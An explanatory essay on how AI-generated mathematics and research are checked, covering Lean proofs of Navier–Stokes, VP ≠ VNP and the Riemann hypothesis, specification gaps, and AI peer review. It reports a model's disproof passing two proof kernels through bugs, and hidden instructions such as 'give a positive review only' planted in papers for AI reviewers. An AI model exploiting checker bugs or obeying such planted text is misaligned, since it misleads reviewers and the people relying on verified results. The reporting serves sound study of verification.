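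A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, had also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. The proof placed an expression where Lean's kernel did not check it and gave it a form that the old nanoda accepted. It is unclear whether the model had information about the nanoda bug, which someone had reported a week before the Lean one. A second kernel is still useful, since getting the disproof past both took two different bugs, but people need current versions of both.

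The other gap, a *specification gap*, is a difference between what was formally checked and what someone claims in words. It is probably more common. The operators of the Artificial Wasteland site applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The kernels could not have found any of these gaps, though one small site can't establish how common they are.

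### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and verifying the Lean version. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

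The equations describe an incompressible fluid:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = ν∆**u** − ∇*p* + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, and **f** is an outside force, such as stirring. The problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can blow up under a smooth outside force, which the official description of the prize problem accepts.

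Without the word "smooth", the theorem would be almost trivial. We could take any swirling pattern, let its speed grow like 1/(1 − *t*) so that it becomes infinite at time 1, and define **f** as whatever makes the equation hold. The fluid would blow up, but only because the force did too. A formal statement that omitted the smoothness condition would have a short, correct and uninteresting proof, much like `prime_add_two`.

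On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up without an outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026), along with a similar proof by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions.

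The November theorem is stronger than OpenAI's. A force of zero is smooth, so a blow-up without a force also proves OpenAI's theorem. The reverse does not hold, because the force in OpenAI's theorem might cause the blow-up. The statement "Navier–Stokes blow-up has been proved in Lean" could refer to either theorem, but only the November one shows that a fluid can blow up without a force.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

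Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, arguing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can repair or replace steps, as long as the result compiles. They also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this task is even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve.

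If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the written argument has gaps. People can also still check one particular statement despite a general limit on translation. However, a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't rely on the Lean check to verify that step, because the Lean proof may reach the same conclusion another way.

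### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released a proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

The conjecture is about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a formula. The usual example compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are:

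- determinant = *ad* − *bc*
- permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and combine the products for every such choice. The formulas differ only in the signs of these products. The determinant's signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find it for an *n*×*n* table in about *n*³ steps. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, the work for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method that uses only addition and multiplication.

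VP contains the families of formulas that need only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that appears larger and includes the permanent. The two proofs show that VNP is larger, so the permanent, unlike the determinant, can't be computed with a polynomial number of these operations. Before these proofs, nobody had proved that the permanent of an *m*×*m* table needs more than about *m*² log *m* operations.

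The title of Anthropic's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", leaves out a detail that the formal statement has to get right. A *field* is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A theorem that the permanent is hard over every field would therefore be false, and the proof has to use another formula from VNP in these fields.

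Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Claude found the result and wrote both the 70-page paper and the Lean proof, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. The Lean proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI's Lean proof takes a different approach and has about 440,000 lines.

To know what was proved, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, such as those of a circuit and its size. Having two proofs also helps. Different companies prepared the two sets of definitions, so the same mistake is less likely to appear in both. If both sets are right, someone could prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent.

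VP ≠ VNP does not settle the more famous question of whether P = NP. A circuit in Valiant's problem can only add and multiply, and it has to produce the right formula for any numbers. An ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which allows more possible shortcuts.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an internal model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more.

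According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published some formalisations before they were complete.

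OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean version. Trying to formalize the argument in Lean would almost certainly have exposed the mistake, because Lean's kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign.

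OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. It is unclear how many of the 14 had Lean versions. A Lean version would not necessarily have prevented all these problems, because the formal statement can be correct while the sentence in the paper leaves out an assumption.

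Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code have been withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it is only a lower limit on the share with serious errors. Readers found the sign error quickly, but they may take far longer to read the rest. OpenAI warns in its own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

### The matrix multiplication exponent

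In November, OpenAI added a 111-page preprint with a smaller specification gap. It concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which is the smallest power for which two *n*×*n* matrices can be multiplied in about *n*^ω operations. The product has *n*² entries, so ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

By October, OpenAI's model had lowered the best known upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, from about 2.371 to 9/4 (2.25). Several people have since found their own proofs or extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it. The November preprint proves that no method can beat 9/4, which settles the value of ω.

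The theorem in the preprint covers methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide, but the Lean statement does not allow division. This makes the Lean statement weaker, because a proof that no division-free method beats an exponent of 9/4 does not by itself rule out a faster method that divides. Torres pointed out the gap on 30 November, and Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that it was still open that day.

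For the exponent, an argument that Volker Strassen published in 1973 closes the gap. Division can be replaced with a series:

1/(1 − *x*) = 1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + …

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of terms that each multiply two inputs, so an algorithm can ignore every term that multiplies three or more. It therefore needs only the first few terms of each series and can replace every division with a fixed number of additions and multiplications. This slows the algorithm by at most a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent.

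Strassen's argument starts by shifting the inputs so that the algorithm never divides by zero, which is always possible in an infinite field. If a method with division works as a general formula over a finite field, it also works over a larger, infinite one, where the Lean theorem and Strassen's argument together rule out any exponent below 9/4. So the exponent is 9/4 with or without division, though the last step is ordinary mathematics that the Lean proof does not contain.

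The preprint also proves that multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n* ≥ 2, not counting additions. The Lean statement counts additions too and covers only how fast the total grows, so anyone who needs the exact bound has to rely on the written proof.

The Lean statement also does not include a result that may prove just as important. As a step towards its theorem, the preprint shows that the number of operations a circuit needs to decide whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. Earlier lower bounds for such problems grew only in proportion to the length. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI had noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

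### Formal checks for hardware

Chip designers also use formal proofs, often to show that a changed circuit still does the same thing as the old one. Suppose an agent replaces

(*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*)

with *a* AND (*b* OR *c*), which saves one gate. An *equivalence checker* connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds a comparison whose output is 1 whenever they disagree. It then looks for an input that produces a 1. If it finds one, the engineer can see exactly where the new circuit goes wrong. If it proves that there is none, the circuits agree on every input.

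A computer can check a circuit with three inputs by trying all eight combinations. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input combinations, too many to try one by one, so the checker uses a *SAT solver*, a program that can rule out huge groups of combinations at once. Some solvers also output a proof that a much smaller program can check, just as Lean's kernel checks a proof from an untrusted model. Lean can also be used to verify hardware.

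Most chips also have memory, so their output depends on what happened earlier. The checker therefore has to prove that the old and new circuits start in matching states, and that if their states match before a clock cycle, they give the same output and their states still match afterwards. By induction, the circuits then give the same output on every cycle.

This works best if the new design stores the same values at the same times. A bigger change can break the match and still be correct. For example, when the agents in auto-arch-tournament moved division into a slower unit, the processor took a different number of cycles to finish some instructions. It then makes more sense to check the processor against a specification of what each instruction should do. A complete proof can be too difficult, so engineers often check only the first few dozen cycles after a reset, which can miss bugs that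 take longer to appear.

A formal check is no better than its reference. If the old circuit has a bug, an equivalent new one has it too. If the specification does not define what should happen when a calculation is interrupted, the proof does not cover that case.

Formal checks of chip designs normally treat every signal as a 0 or 1 that settles before the next clock cycle, so they can't show how fast the clock can run. Designers still have to work that out from the layout. The checks don't measure power either, and an equivalent circuit might use twice as much. An agent that searches for better chips can use a formal check to reject broken designs, but it needs other measurements to tell whether a correct design is an improvement.

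The quantum circuits from ECDSA.Fail are allowed to fail on a few inputs, so they would need a different kind of theorem. An equivalence checker would find one of those inputs and reject the circuit. A useful theorem would have to state that the share of inputs on which the circuit fails is below a set limit.

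## How people review and understand automated work

Lean's kernel can confirm a theorem by checking a proof that nobody has read, but people still have to judge whether the result matters and understand it well enough to build on it. Confirming a result, judging its importance and understanding it can take very different amounts of time. When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians confirmed it in about a day, and they had known for more than a century that a proof would matter. Two weeks later, the readable accounts of the proof still left out its hardest part.

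### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than √*x*, and that the error at a trillion is less than about 1.1 million.

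Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum does not converge. The hypothesis is that every *s* at which ζ equals zero has real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The *generalised* Riemann hypothesis (GRH) extends this claim to a family of related functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7.

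On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with Claude. The proof was 175,187 files of Lean code, without a paper. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this number a joke, and gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

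Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file the same day, and two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof establishes the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. This removes most of the worry about a specification gap, because Alpöge had not written that statement to suit his proof.

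The confirmation is useful by itself. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "assume GRH", and those theorems now hold without that assumption. But the people who ran the checks didn't have to follow the argument, so they learned nothing that would help with a different problem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

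### The G.R.H. Polymath project

On 24 November, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman used Terence Tao's blog to propose G.R.H. Polymath, a collaborative effort to extract a readable proof from the code. Polymath projects, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009, are open online collaborations in which anyone can contribute a small step. They usually try to find a proof, but this one set out to explain an existing one.

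Torres lists four aims. The organisers want to coordinate the work of checking and shortening the code, produce a readable version of the proof, work out how it relates to earlier papers, and explore whatever mathematical ideas in it are new. Discussion takes place on a public chat forum.

A reader who faces 17 million lines first needs a map. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code. The outline goes like this:

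1. **Bound a sum over primes.** The proof shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below roughly √*x* throughout long stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y*^1.5, for arbitrarily large *Y*.
2. **Rule out zeros on one side.** Each zero of ζ adds a wave to the distribution of the primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.6 would cause swings of about *x*^0.6, which the bound does not allow.
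3. **Use symmetry.** The zeros in question lie symmetrically around the line with real part ½. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Specialists know how to do the second and third steps, and Lean has checked them separately with the bound as an assumption. The first step is the difficult one. It uses chains of about √*x* "theta lifts" (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another) and several other advanced parts of number theory.

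The written accounts so far explain how the bound leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the bound is true. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Holtz (2026) gave a shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* on 2 December, but notes in the abstract that a key arithmetic bound "is not derived here".

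Other people tried to shorten the Lean code.

| Version | Date of count | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| Original after trimming by volunteers | 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Rewritten, readable edition | 25 November | 477,927 |
| Rewritten, compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 |

The first three counts are from Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. The last is from Rubinstein, who puts the readable edition at only about 300,000 lines. The two may have counted differently, for example by including or excluding comments. Either way, nearly all of the reduction came from a single rewrite by Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude. Rubinstein then checked the compact edition, and six kernels accepted it.

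Volunteers and their agents merged more than 6,000 changes in a week. The last 2,000 or so, made after the rewrite, barely changed the length and removed only 1.5% of the definitions and theorems the result depends on. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger idea. Counting merged changes would have made that week look much more productive than it was.

It is too early to judge the Polymath project, which was less than two weeks old in early December. Rubinstein's guide predates the proposal, and the short Lean proof came from Anthropic, so neither shows what the project can do. The project should at least find readers easily. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne discuss it.

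### Who has to explain a result

Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026). He argued that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but that a proof can now exist without that understanding, and it would make no sense to throw this one away. He compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book containing the proof off a library shelf so that everyone can try to read it, but later withdrew the comparison because it made Alpöge's part sound too passive.

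Calegari's argument is strongest for a proof that a kernel has accepted, because other people can safely build on that proof even if its author can't answer their questions. When a company releases an unexplained manuscript without a Lean version, readers have to find the errors as well as work out the ideas.

Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October were of this kind. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and which are already known, and that OpenAI neglected this duty. Volunteers have taken on some of this work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite the manuscripts and complete their citations.

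Mathematicians have usually rewarded the first person to prove something, and a few now want to change that. Tao argued in a lecture this summer that they should put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition, refereeing and giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes academic credit for a "motivated explanation", comparable to the credit for solving an open problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did similar work when they rewrote Claude's algorithm for the problem behind 3SUM. But they were experts working on one short argument, and a hiring committee would find it much harder to compare explanations than to check who proved a theorem first.

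### Deciding what deserves attention

The Riemann hypothesis was clearly important, but someone has to decide which of the hundreds of less famous results to read first. Neither a proof-checking kernel nor a test suite can do this. OpenAI overlooked a major result in its own preprint on matrix multiplication until outsiders noticed it. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) judged that the October release contained some tremendous ideas but made very little progress on the central problems of the Langlands programme. Few people know this large part of modern number theory well enough to make that judgement.

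*Palomar* (Tao, 2026) introduces a registry of results verified in Lean, meant for readers who can't tell for themselves whether a Lean project proves what its authors claim. The registry helps confirm results but doesn't settle whether they are important. People can debate their importance on MathHelm (2026), a new forum for discussing AI-generated papers.

AI is not yet reliable for checking whether a result is new. René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested fifteen AI search tools on 48 known replication studies of charitable giving. Torres reports that the best tool found about a third of them and all fifteen together found half. A reviewer who relied on such a tool could easily mistake an old result for a new one.

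### More papers, and more reviews written by AI

Most research outside mathematics can't be checked in Lean, so it depends on reviewers, who were struggling with the volume even before agents wrote papers. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,000 in 2025. ICLR received about 11,600 for 2025 and 19,490 for 2026. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because language models had made them easy to produce.

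AI explains only part of the increase, since machine learning was growing quickly before chatbots existed. Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who seemed to have adopted language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv than those who had not. They also found that polished prose had become a poor sign of quality, which makes reviewing harder because busy reviewers can no longer pick out weak papers by their bad writing.

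Many reviewers also use AI. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Detectors make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain, but errors are unlikely to account for most of the 21%.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on the task. A 2025 benchmark called SPOT used 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to require a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its complaints matched a known error. The 6% figure probably understates o3's accuracy, because a complaint about a real error counted as wrong if the error was not on the list.

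Federico Bianchi, James Zou and colleagues avoided this problem in December 2025 by asking experts to judge an AI checker's complaints directly. They had built the checker on GPT-5 and used it to look for objective mistakes in published machine learning papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated numbers. The experts upheld 263 of the 316 complaints they examined, or 83%. All the papers had already passed human review, but most of the mistakes were minor, and the 83% does not measure how many others the checker missed.

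Human reviewers are not a very high standard either. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2021, they reached different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

The case for AI review is strongest for errors that are tedious to look for. A 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils multiplied a safe daily dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by a body weight of 60 kilograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. The error made people's estimated exposure look close to the safe limit, when it was less than a tenth of it. The reviewers missed the mistake, but a language model can find it in seconds when asked to redo the arithmetic.

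The political scientist Carlisle Rainey gives a subtler example, which Torres summarises. A paper describes a statistical assumption as N(0, 2), meaning a normal distribution with a variance of 2. But Stan, a popular statistics program, treats the second number as the standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. A reviewer who reads only the paper can't see the mismatch, while an agent can compare the paper with the code. Rainey argues that researchers should at least use agents for this kind of check.

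AI can also help people write better reviews. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar, James Zou and colleagues sent some reviewers automatic comments on their drafts, for example when a criticism was too vague to act on, but left the judgements to the reviewers. About 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews, and other researchers who did not know which version was which generally preferred the revised ones.

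Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of GRH was a public test of AI review. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on the same day that Alpöge released his proof. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Masullo had used no AI and that Conrad had studied the argument for months. About eight hours later, before any human referee could have read the whole draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

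The proof may still be correct. Calegari also received AI analyses pointing to "serious" errors, but he gave them little weight because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. A list of possible errors saves an expert time only if most are real, and an expert still has to decide which are fatal.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers have tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with concealed instructions such as "give a positive review only", often in white text on a white background. Human readers don't see these instructions, but a language model receives them with the rest of the paper and may obey them instead of treating them as text to assess.

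In November 2026, Retraction Watch reported that the researcher Nick Brown had found such instructions in the figures of published papers. Text inside an image is harder to detect because a search of the document's text will not find it. The cases show that the instructions got past editors, but not that they worked. To establish that, we would need to know whether the reviewers used AI and whether the same papers would have got worse reviews without the hidden text.

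An instruction hidden in a paper could, if it works, do more damage than one biased referee. Journals ask several people to review a paper partly so that their mistakes cancel out. If all the reviewers paste the paper into similar chatbots, the same hidden instruction could influence every review. An editor could reduce the risk by giving the AI only what a human reader can see, but nobody has shown that this stops every version of the trick.

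### Working practices that help people keep up

Independent reproduction has the best record. A retest on fresh inputs revealed the error rate of the best July circuit in the quantum contest, and several groups rebuilt the Riemann proof on their own machines. Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks and a dated log that includes the problems he ran into. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run the checks, although Claude had helped to find the proof. The kernels, not Claude, determined whether the proof passed, and anyone can run the scripts without Claude.

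A record that links each reported number to its output file makes reproduction much easier. The Society of AI Scientists kept such a ledger on a large scale, but no one compared the project with a similar one that kept no record. Reviewers can use the record to catch copying mistakes and invented results, but not to tell whether the experiment was badly designed.

Many teams also have a second agent review the first one's work. Yue Shen did this in a protein design competition and found that the reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. Using a model from a different family should help, but perhaps less than people hope. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. Models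 from the same company agreed more often, but the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents, chooses reviewers from different families where it can, though it has not yet shown that this improves the reviews.

Small changes are easier to read than large ones. The usual evidence is an old study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. It found that reviewers caught fewer defects when they read more than about 400 lines at a time or more than 500 lines an hour. The study was not a controlled experiment, and nobody knows whether the same limits apply to code from agents. If the hourly limit did apply, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 17 years to read the original Riemann proof but only about four weeks to read the compact edition,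 though understanding it would take far longer.

Logs of failed attempts have the least evidence to support them. Contestants in ECDSA.Fail used them, but there was no comparison group to show whether they helped. Reviewers also need these logs to judge whether a success was luck. Because the InnovationEval write-ups left things out, a log that the software keeps automatically seems safer than one the agent writes.

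### Who will be able to check

Checking automated work requires people with enough expertise, and many early-career mathematicians are unsure whether they will stay in the field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the Riemann proof, so the share could well be higher now. The survey measured what people expected rather than how many left, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

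People who review automated work may lose the ability to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Automation leaves people with the job of stepping in when it fails, but takes away the practice that would prepare them to do so.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Yuichi Mori and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

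Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. The AI group was not significantly faster. The trial was a single short session, so it is better evidence about learning a new skill than about losing an old one.

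A kernel can check the steps in 17 million lines of formal proof, so a mathematician doesn't have to follow them. Checking may therefore need less skill in future, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim, and fields without formal proofs have no such shortcut.

Others think teaching can preserve the skill. Students have always practised on problems with known answers, and Calegari tells his students that the goal is to understand, not to be first. He adds that mathematicians have far more control over how they hire, publish and train students than over AI companies. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) presents a report in which the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences lists skills and independent verification among its priorities. Tao (2026) goes further in *Math 2.0*, where he wants AI tools to support the community's understanding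 instead of mainly solving open problems.

None of these proposals has much evidence behind it yet, though Shen and Tamkin's trial gives them some support. Participants who asked the AI to explain things scored much better than those who just had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

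## Whether checking limits the speed of research

Agents can already produce results faster than people can read them, and several writers conclude that checking will now set the pace of research. Their argument goes like this:

1. Agents are making new candidates (proofs, designs, hypotheses) cheaper faster than they are making checking cheaper.
2. Nobody can safely build on an unchecked result.
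3. Research can therefore advance only as fast as people and machines can check it.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which often goes unstated: nothing else in the process is slower than checking.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu make the fullest case that checking is the limit in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that the scarce input in an economy full of agents is "human verification bandwidth", meaning people's capacity to check what agents did and take responsibility for it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to science, where ideas have become abundant but experiments remain slow and costly.

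Others emphasise limits other than checking. The economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues stress human judgement, such as recognising which opportunities are worth pursuing. Catalini and colleagues reply that a person who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist at Google, told R&D World in 2025 that the constraint was shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives more weight to physical work and to institutions, including approvals, hiring and peer review.

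### How much one slow step matters

Suppose a project takes ten days, seven to produce candidates and three to check them. If agents produce the candidates ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 days, so it is 2.7 times faster overall. Even if producing candidates took no time, the three days of checking would remain, limiting the overall speed-up to about 3.3 times.

In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

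speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967.

In the example, checking grew from 30% of the time to 81%. Doubling the agents' speed again would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.0, while doubling checking speed would raise it to 4.5. A team that already uses agents heavily may therefore gain more from improving its tests than from improving its agents.

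However, the formula applies to any slow step, such as three days spent waiting for a computer or a delivery of chemicals, so it does not show that checking is what limits the speed of research. It also assumes that each useful result needs a fixed amount of checking, but agents can increase or reduce that amount.

### When more candidates mean more reading

Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 2% are good. An automatic check passes 95% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. It accepts 19 of the 20 good candidates and about ten of the 980 bad ones, so about 66% of the accepted results are good. If a person then spends three hours reading each accepted result, that takes about 86 hours.

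If the agents produce 10,000 candidates but the extra 9,000 are all bad, only 0.2% are good. The same check accepts the same 19 good candidates along with about 100 bad ones, so only 16% of the accepted results are good. Reading them takes about 356 hours, four times as long as before, and the team finds no more good results.

The table shows how the outcome changes under other assumptions.

| Candidates | Check | Accepted | Share good | Hours of reading |
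|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 2% good | Passes 1% of bad ones | 29 | 66% | 86 |
| 10,000, 0.2% good | Passes 1% of bad ones | 119 | 16% | 356 |
| 10,000, 2% good | Passes 1% of bad ones | 288 | 66% | 864 |
| 10,000, 0.2% good | Passes 0.1% of bad ones | 29 | 66% | 87 |
| 10,000, 0.2% good | Two checks with independent errors | 19 | 95% | 57 |
| 10,000, 0.2% good | Two checks that share 60% of their false acceptances | 78 | 23% | 234 |

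Having more candidates does not by itself increase the reading time per good result. If 2% of the 10,000 candidates are good, the reading takes 864 hours but yields 190 good results, at the same 4.5 hours each as before. The time per good result rises when the share of good candidates falls, as it tends to late in a search, when the easy improvements are gone. A check that passes a tenth as many bad candidates fully offsets that rise.

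### Whether checking stays expensive

Catalini and colleagues express the imbalance in two formulas. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying it is

expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

An error in a program can show up in milliseconds, but it can take years to learn whether an investment in a start-up was a good one. Experience lowers the cost of checking because experts can often predict the outcome. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their efficiency, checking becomes more expensive.

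Computing power appears in the first formula but not the second, which amounts to assuming that it does not directly reduce the effort of human checking. Any check that a program can perform, such as a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), counts as ordinary execution, so "verification" means only the checking left for people. Under that definition, better automatic checks can't prove the theory wrong, but they can leave people with very little to check. Predicting the speed of research would require knowing how much human checking remains.

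Checking can slow mathematical research very little. A formal proof almost eliminates the risk of wrongly accepting the stated theorem, so bad candidates use some computer time but nobody has to read them. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but only once per theorem, not once per failed attempt. The formal check can also be quick compared with the search. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search took 88 hours and the Lean work that followed took 17, so eliminating the Lean time would have made the whole project only 1.2 times faster.

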